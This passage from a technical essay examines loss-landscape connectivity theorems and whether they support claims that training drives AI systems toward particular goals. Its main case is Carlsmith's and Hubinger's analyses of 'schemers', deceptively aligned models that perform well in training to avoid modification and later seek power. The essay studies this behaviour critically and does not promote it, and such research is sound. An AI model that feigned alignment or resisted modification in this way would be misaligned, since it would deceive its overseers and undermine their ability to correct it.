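The argument fails for deep transformers, because each layer changes the input to the next and the output is no longer an average over heads. For these models, Liu and Herty prove only local convergence, under squared loss and without noise. Their result requires the neural tangent kernel to be well behaved at the start and the starting loss to be within λ₀⁴/(16L(λ₀ + 2ΛL)) of the minimum, where λ₀ and Λ are the lower and upper limits on the kernel's eigenvalues and L measures how fast the kernel changes. With λ₀ = 1, Λ = 10 and L = 1, this limit is about 0.003. Lowering λ₀ to 0.1 reduces it to about 0.0000003.

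*Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (Gabet, Boursier and Boyer, 2026) analyses a single attention head that classifies points from two overlapping clouds. The prompt contains infinitely many labelled points, and the best classifier is linear. They prove that every local minimum is global unless the centres of the clouds are mirror images about the origin. All other points with zero gradient are saddles with a direction of downward curvature, so the degenerate saddles of deep linear networks do not occur here.

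The landscape is nevertheless *noncoercive*, meaning the parameters can grow without limit while the loss stays low. The head computes a linear function plus r·σ(s₀ + s·x), where σ is the sigmoid, s₀ is a constant set by the class sizes, and r and s depend on the parameters. With one input and clouds of equal size, s₀ = 0. Setting s = 1/r and adding −r/2 − x/4 to the linear part almost cancels the sigmoid term. At x = 2, the remaining error is 0.12 for r = 1, 0.0017 for r = 10 and 0.00002 for r = 100. The loss approaches its minimum as r goes to infinity.

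Gabet and colleagues do not claim that gradient flow escapes in this way. They prove convergence only for starting points near one family of solutions and for certain special starting points when the classes are balanced and symmetric. As in the teacher–student experiments, all the exact solutions compute the same function.

Huan and Yuan treat deep transformers with cross-entropy, which is closer to practice, but their convergence results require added assumptions. One is a *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, under which the squared gradient norm is at least a constant multiple of the excess loss. Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved a bound of this kind near a random start. Huan and Yuan state that such conditions do not follow from the transformer architecture alone.

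### Missing the conditions does not prove that bad valleys exist

A network that is too narrow for Nguyen's connection theorem may still have connected sublevel sets. Nguyen's disconnection theorem does not determine whether language models do, since it covers only networks with one hidden layer that can fit the data exactly. It also requires as many linearly independent targets as hidden neurons. If each target gives probability 1 to one token and all 250,624 tokens occur, an exact fit needs at least 250,624 neurons, while the independence condition allows at most 250,624. The theorem would therefore apply only at a width of exactly 250,624, and not even there with cross-entropy, because no exact fit exists.

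Venturi and colleagues constructed bad valleys for any width, but their construction depends on worst-case data distributions. Nobody has shown that text is such a distribution for a transformer.

Training runs give indirect evidence that language models rarely get trapped in bad valleys. Four K2-Horizon models, which differ almost tenfold in size and include both dense and mixture-of-experts designs, followed nearly identical loss curves after rescaling. If training often got trapped at random loss values, the curves should have diverged. The agreement does not rule out an obstacle that affects all four models alike, and it gives no information about low-loss networks that training never approaches.

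Researchers often picture the loss surface around a trained model as a river valley, with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downwards. At a high learning rate, the parameters bounce between the walls while they move along the valley. Lowering the learning rate lets them settle on the floor, and averaging the parameters from different moments in training has a similar effect. If the walls are quadratic and the bounces independent, averaging four points removes three quarters of the extra loss from bouncing.

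K2-Horizon's developers relied on this effect. They kept the learning rate high to the end of pretraining, then averaged four checkpoints spaced 1,500 steps apart instead of lowering the rate as usual. Later they used reinforcement learning to train five copies of the model, each in a different domain, and merged the weights into one model that kept most of the gains. Both results suggest that networks with a shared training history lie in the same low-loss region, unlike the independently trained language models that still had barriers after matching.

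Training does not follow a descent path through the landscape, though. DeepSeek's engineers report sudden spikes in the loss, which they trace to extreme values in the expert layers. K2-Horizon's monitor could return a run to an earlier checkpoint if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps and exceeded 1.2 at least once. *Kimi K2* (2025), by contrast, reports pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike, using an optimizer that its developers had modified for stability. Rollbacks undo some of the increases in loss, so large temporary increases are less likely to lead the model to new regions of the landscape.

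## Arguments about AI goals that appeal to high dimension

A network with billions of parameters can change in billions of independent directions. Some writers on AI risk suggest that this lets training nearly always find a route to whichever goal it favours. The connectivity theorems supply some of the steps this argument needs, but not all of them.

### The objection from small steps

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* is about *schemers*, AI systems that seek high reward in training in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the *episode*, the period over which training directly pressures the system to optimize. It also needs *situational awareness*, which includes knowing that it is in training and how training works.

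Such a goal might arise for unrelated reasons and only later give the system a motive to scheme, or training might create the goal because scheming earns more reward. Carlsmith's objection concerns the second route.

The example comes from *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022). Suppose an AI system understands its situation but has learned the goal of collecting gold coins in the current episode, which only roughly matches the intended goal, so it misses some reward. If training changed this goal to collecting gold coins over all time, the system would have a reason to do exactly what training rewards, because training would then leave its goal unchanged and it could collect coins later. Hubinger describes this as a short, simple change that brings the best performance the system's understanding allows.

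But gradient descent responds only to the effects of tiny changes. Carlsmith doubts that slightly lengthening the system's time horizon would earn any extra reward. If the system still cannot escape modification within the longer horizon, it gains nothing by scheming. Carlsmith compares this with a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny adjustment to his synapses would make him care above all about the distant future. Changing the system's goals is harder still if it has no separate "goal slot", because training would then have to rebuild some of its planning machinery too.

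A toy calculation shows what the objection depends on. Let m be the share of the system's motivation that concerns coins over all time. The reward is 0.8 at m = 0, where the system doesn't scheme, and 1 at m = 1, where it schemes fully. In the first row of the table, scheming increases in proportion to m. In the second, it rises sharply around m = ½, and the reward is 0.8 + 0.2σ(20(m − ½)), where σ is the sigmoid. The third row subtracts 0.1m(1 − m) because the system wastes effort on later coins.

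| How scheming sets in | Reward at m = 0.25 | Reward at m = 0.5 | Slope at m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| Suddenly | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.0002 |
| Suddenly, with wasted effort | 0.78 | 0.88 | −0.1 |

Every row has the same start and end points, but gradient descent gets a useful push towards scheming only in the first. The push is about 1,100 times weaker in the second row, and gradient descent reduces m in the third.

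Carlsmith also describes a case that resembles the first row. A long-term curiosity drive might arise among many other drives and cause a small amount of scheming. Once the machinery for scheming works, each small increase in its influence raises the reward a little, so training can gradually strengthen it.

### "Find a way"

Carlsmith does not consider the objection decisive. He grants in *Scheming AIs* that people have poor intuitions about what small improvements can reach in a very high-dimensional space, and cites the mistaken claim that eyes could not evolve. In the report's section *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, he adds that such a space might let SGD "find a way" to the kind of model it favours. Enough training would then produce that kind of model, whatever kind SGD had produced first.

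This would not necessarily produce schemers. Carlsmith notes that a schemer can have a simpler goal than other models but must do extra reasoning about when to behave well. SGD might therefore turn a reward-seeking model into a schemer if it favoured simplicity strongly enough, or a schemer into a reward-seeking model if it favoured speed. Carlsmith then assumes that the order of training does matter, and still rates the objection from small steps as relatively strong.

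The eye is also a limited precedent, because the gradual path that people had overlooked met the reachability constraint: each step brought a benefit. A patch of light-sensitive cells is useful before there is a lens, and a crude lens is useful before a sharp one.

High dimension makes it easier to find a downhill direction, but harder to hit a particular target by chance. Suppose that at a point with zero gradient, the loss surface is equally likely to curve up or down in each of D directions, independently. The chance that it curves up in all of them is 2⁻ᴰ, or about 10⁻³⁰ for D = 100, so there is almost always a way down. But a random direction is typically almost perpendicular to the direction of a given target. The cosine of the angle between them typically has a magnitude of about 1/√D, or 0.001 for a million parameters.

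Both figures are idealized. The curvatures of real networks are not independent, and ReLU networks have flat bad minima at any width. The networks with a given goal also fill a region, which is easier to reach than a single point.

### High and low path dependence

Hubinger distinguishes *high path dependence*, where training runs can end in very different models depending on what each run learns first, from *low path dependence*, where similar runs all end in essentially the same simple model. Hubinger suggests that high dimension could lead to low path dependence if training can reach the whole set of minimal-loss networks and ends at the simplest one.

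The table gives Hubinger's predictions for three kinds of model. All three fully understand the intended goal and perform perfectly in training. The deceptively aligned model corresponds to Carlsmith's schemer.

| Model | Why it performs well | Under high path dependence | Under low path dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | It has the intended goal | Unlikely, because training must perfect the goal before the model understands training | Complex, because the weights must specify the whole goal |
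| Corrigibly aligned | It aims to find out what its developers want and do that | A long path, because training must keep correcting where the model looks for the answer | Somewhat simpler |
| Deceptively aligned | It has another long-term goal and wants to avoid modification | A short path, because its existing goals only have to become long-term | Simplest, because any long-term goal will do, but slower to run |

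Hubinger concludes that deceptive alignment is the likely default whether path dependence is high or low, and leans slightly towards low path dependence. The evidence for high path dependence includes fine-tuned copies of BERT that generalized differently, and reinforcement learning runs that succeed or fail depending on the random seed. The evidence for low path dependence includes grokking and a comparison between gradient descent and drawing random networks until one fits the data. The two methods found particular solutions with similar probabilities, although random drawing follows no path.

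Grokking is weaker support than it seems, because it did not occur when Tian and colleagues changed only how they split the sums. In those runs, training did not search the whole low-loss set and pick the general rule.

Kirk, a researcher in reinforcement learning, questioned whether making a goal long-term is a simple change, because the system must already be able to plan over long periods and some learned goals make sense only at a certain time, such as wrapping up a task near the end of an episode. Kirk also argued that a system that fully understands the training objective could adopt that objective just as easily as a long-term goal of its own. After talking with Hubinger, Kirk accepted the simplicity argument, but only when path dependence is low.

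In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) list an abundance of low-loss paths between dissimilar solutions as a possible cause of low path dependence. High path dependence may arise because some mechanisms consist of many parts in sequence that are not useful separately. Both causes can be present in the same network, since a path can exist without any gradient along it.

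An experiment in the comments on their article illustrates this. A commenter trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 neurons on toy data and penalized large weights for only about the first 100 steps. The network then divided the data differently from one trained without the penalty, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 further steps.

Another commenter would not call this path dependence, because nearly all random starts might still lead to the same result. Even then, an outcome that random starts produce once in 10¹⁵ runs may be easy to produce on purpose with an early intervention.

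### Whether training order leaves a mark

Brown and Young, whose maze agents kept preferences from their first goal, also modelled how those preferences form. In their model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training on an object adjusts its features' values until their sum reaches a target.

Suppose the target is 4, all values start at 0 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. A black cross is already worth 2, so training on it adds only 1 to each of its features. The final values are 2 for red, 3 for cross and 1 for black. When the agent later chooses between a red ring and a black ring, it picks the red one with probability σ(1), about 73%, because red is worth 1 more than black. If the black cross comes first in training, the probability of picking the red ring is 27%.

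The settings that make a black cross worth 4 form a plane, which is connected. Training moves to the nearest point on this plane, so the end point depends on where the previous stage finished.

In the real agents, reversing the order could change the final preferences considerably when the two goals shared a feature. But a version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the variation. Each agent also had only one random seed.

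Language models provide similar evidence. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with a one-billion-parameter model trained on 49 billion tokens and trained copies of it on 500 million more tokens from different sources. They then gave all the copies the same fine-tuning, after which the copies performed almost identically. Finally, they trained all the copies on the same preferred and rejected answers, which were unrelated to safety. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy that had last read ordinary web text before fine-tuning, and by 24.0 points in the copy that had last read safety text.

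The order of the text mattered as well as its content. Two further copies were given the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. Refusals fell by an average of 20.9 points across three tests when the safety text came last, and by 35.9 points when it came first. The later text had the stronger effect here, whereas in the mazes the first goal persisted through the second stage.

The effect depended on the share of training that the text made up. When Lu and colleagues gave the 500 million tokens to a model that had already trained on 4 trillion, the advantage of safety text fell from 9.1 points to about 0.5. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, 1% would be about 150 billion. Refusal is also a behaviour that doesn't necessarily indicate a goal. The copy trained on safety text refused more harmless requests too.

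*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that shaping a model's character during pretraining substantially improved its misalignment scores after later training. It suggests that starting close to the intended values might keep a model from acquiring a wrong goal early and then protecting it, but leaves testing this to future work.

Kirk (2023), in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, argued that fine-tuning the largest models is probably path-dependent. Fine-tuned copies of smaller models had similar mechanisms only if pretraining had nearly converged, and pretraining of the largest models stops far short of convergence. Kirk wrote the argument in about two hours and presented it as a hypothesis to test.

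### Walking along the set of optimal models

In 2022, a group of alignment researchers hoped to use the connectedness of the set of lowest-loss networks, which they called the *Rashomon manifold*. They proposed to move along it from a trained network to one with equally low loss that people can understand. One method was to look for a point on the manifold where all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, delete that neuron and repeat.

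A critic replied that optimal networks need not be connected, as the neuron swap shows, and that requiring "sufficient" overparameterization would not fix the plan. The critic argued that the theorem would probably hold only if the model were larger than the task it models, and the real world is larger than any AI system. The known width theorems are consistent with this worry, since they require more neurons as the data grow.

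The researchers answered that they had meant only overparameterized networks, and that very large networks trained on natural data seem to have connected optimal sets in practice. They also agreed that a network with fewer neurons might still be impossible to interpret.

Another reader suggested a construction that avoids the size problem. Take two copies of any model and add a switch that uses the first copy with probability p and the second otherwise. The expected loss is

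pL₁ + (1 − p)L₂,

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses of the two copies. Every sublevel set of this combined model is connected, however large the data set. To see why, move the switch fully to the better copy, which never raises the loss. The other copy is now idle, so it can change into any model whose loss is within the limit. Moving the switch to that copy keeps the loss between L₁ and L₂.

This argument doesn't require a wide layer, a special activation or a convex loss. It also works for expected reward if the switch chooses a copy at the start of each episode. Anyone can therefore guarantee connected sublevel sets by doubling the number of parameters and adding one.

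The guarantee does not help training find anything new. While a copy is idle, its gradient is zero, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged. If the idle copy already contained a complete schemer with a higher reward, the gradient would move the switch towards it. At p = 0.99, the second copy receives a gradient, but it learns by small steps like any other network. Carlsmith's objection therefore applies in full to a model whose sublevel sets are all connected.

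### The argument premise by premise

The argument from connectedness to goals needs at least five premises.

1. *From the starting network, a path along which the loss never rises leads to the lowest loss.* The width-N theorems of Venturi and colleagues and of Nguyen prove this under their conditions, but frontier language models do not meet those conditions.
2. *All low-loss networks, including one with the favoured goal, form a connected region.* Nguyen's theorem proves this for certain networks with N + 1 neurons in the first layer, and the two-copy construction guarantees it for any model. In both cases, a network with the favoured goal must also have low loss.
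3. *The optimizer can follow such a path in feasible time.* Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that SGD reaches low loss from a random start in extremely wide networks. However, Furman and colleagues showed that learning can take too long even without bad valleys, and no theorem says that SGD follows the path to a chosen network.
4. *After reaching low loss, the optimizer keeps moving through the region.* Li, Wang and Arora proved this for SGD with label noise, but the drift is too slow for a typical pretraining run, and with squared loss it stops without added noise.
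5. *This movement leads to the same goal from every starting point and after every order of training.* In the two-input model, label noise did erase the effect of the starting weights. Brown and Young's agents and Lu and colleagues' language models, by contrast, still showed effects of training order when training ended.

If all five premises held, training would reach the goal it most favours. The connectivity theorems are relevant only to the first two premises. Even the conclusion does not identify that goal, which can depend on the choice of optimizer.

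### The hopeful version

The same reasoning can support an optimistic conclusion. If training never gets stuck, it should be able to correct a wrong goal and reach the intended one, however badly it started. This version needs the same five premises, plus the premise that training favours the intended goal over every other goal that fits the data. Connectedness does not establish that last premise, because it also implies a path to a schemer with equally low loss.

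The training score alone can't provide it either, as Friedl and colleagues' theorem on honest answers and Lubana and colleagues' experiments with the planted box showed.

Better reasons for hope do not depend on high dimension. Carlsmith points out that training rewards the specified goal by definition, so a system may already be close to that goal by the time it gains situational awareness. If it has learned to collect round gold things in the current episode, changing "round gold things" to "gold coins" may be easier than extending the goal over all time. Before the system has situational awareness, developers can also give it chances to give up coins now for more coins later, and train it not to take them. Carlsmith warns that developers may not think of every wrong goal or know when situational awareness begins.

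### What a theorem would have to say

Suppose a network is trained for T steps with a given optimizer on a given objective. To establish that the trained network has goal G, a theorem would have to show roughly that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random initialization and the sampled data, the network acts on G in at least a fraction 1 − ε of a specified set of new situations.

Such a theorem would concern the paths that the optimizer takes, whereas the connectivity theorems don't involve an optimizer or a number of steps. It would have to use the same objective as developers, including weight decay, changes in the data and rewards for the model's own actions. The new situations would have to include real opportunities to gain power, because a schemer may behave like an aligned model everywhere else.

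The closest existing results are the formulas for where training ends in lazy networks and in the four-parameter model. These formulas do not cover networks that develop their own internal representation of a goal.

A theorem could also settle the question by proving that training almost never produces a network with a certain goal within T steps. The hardness result for parities has this form.
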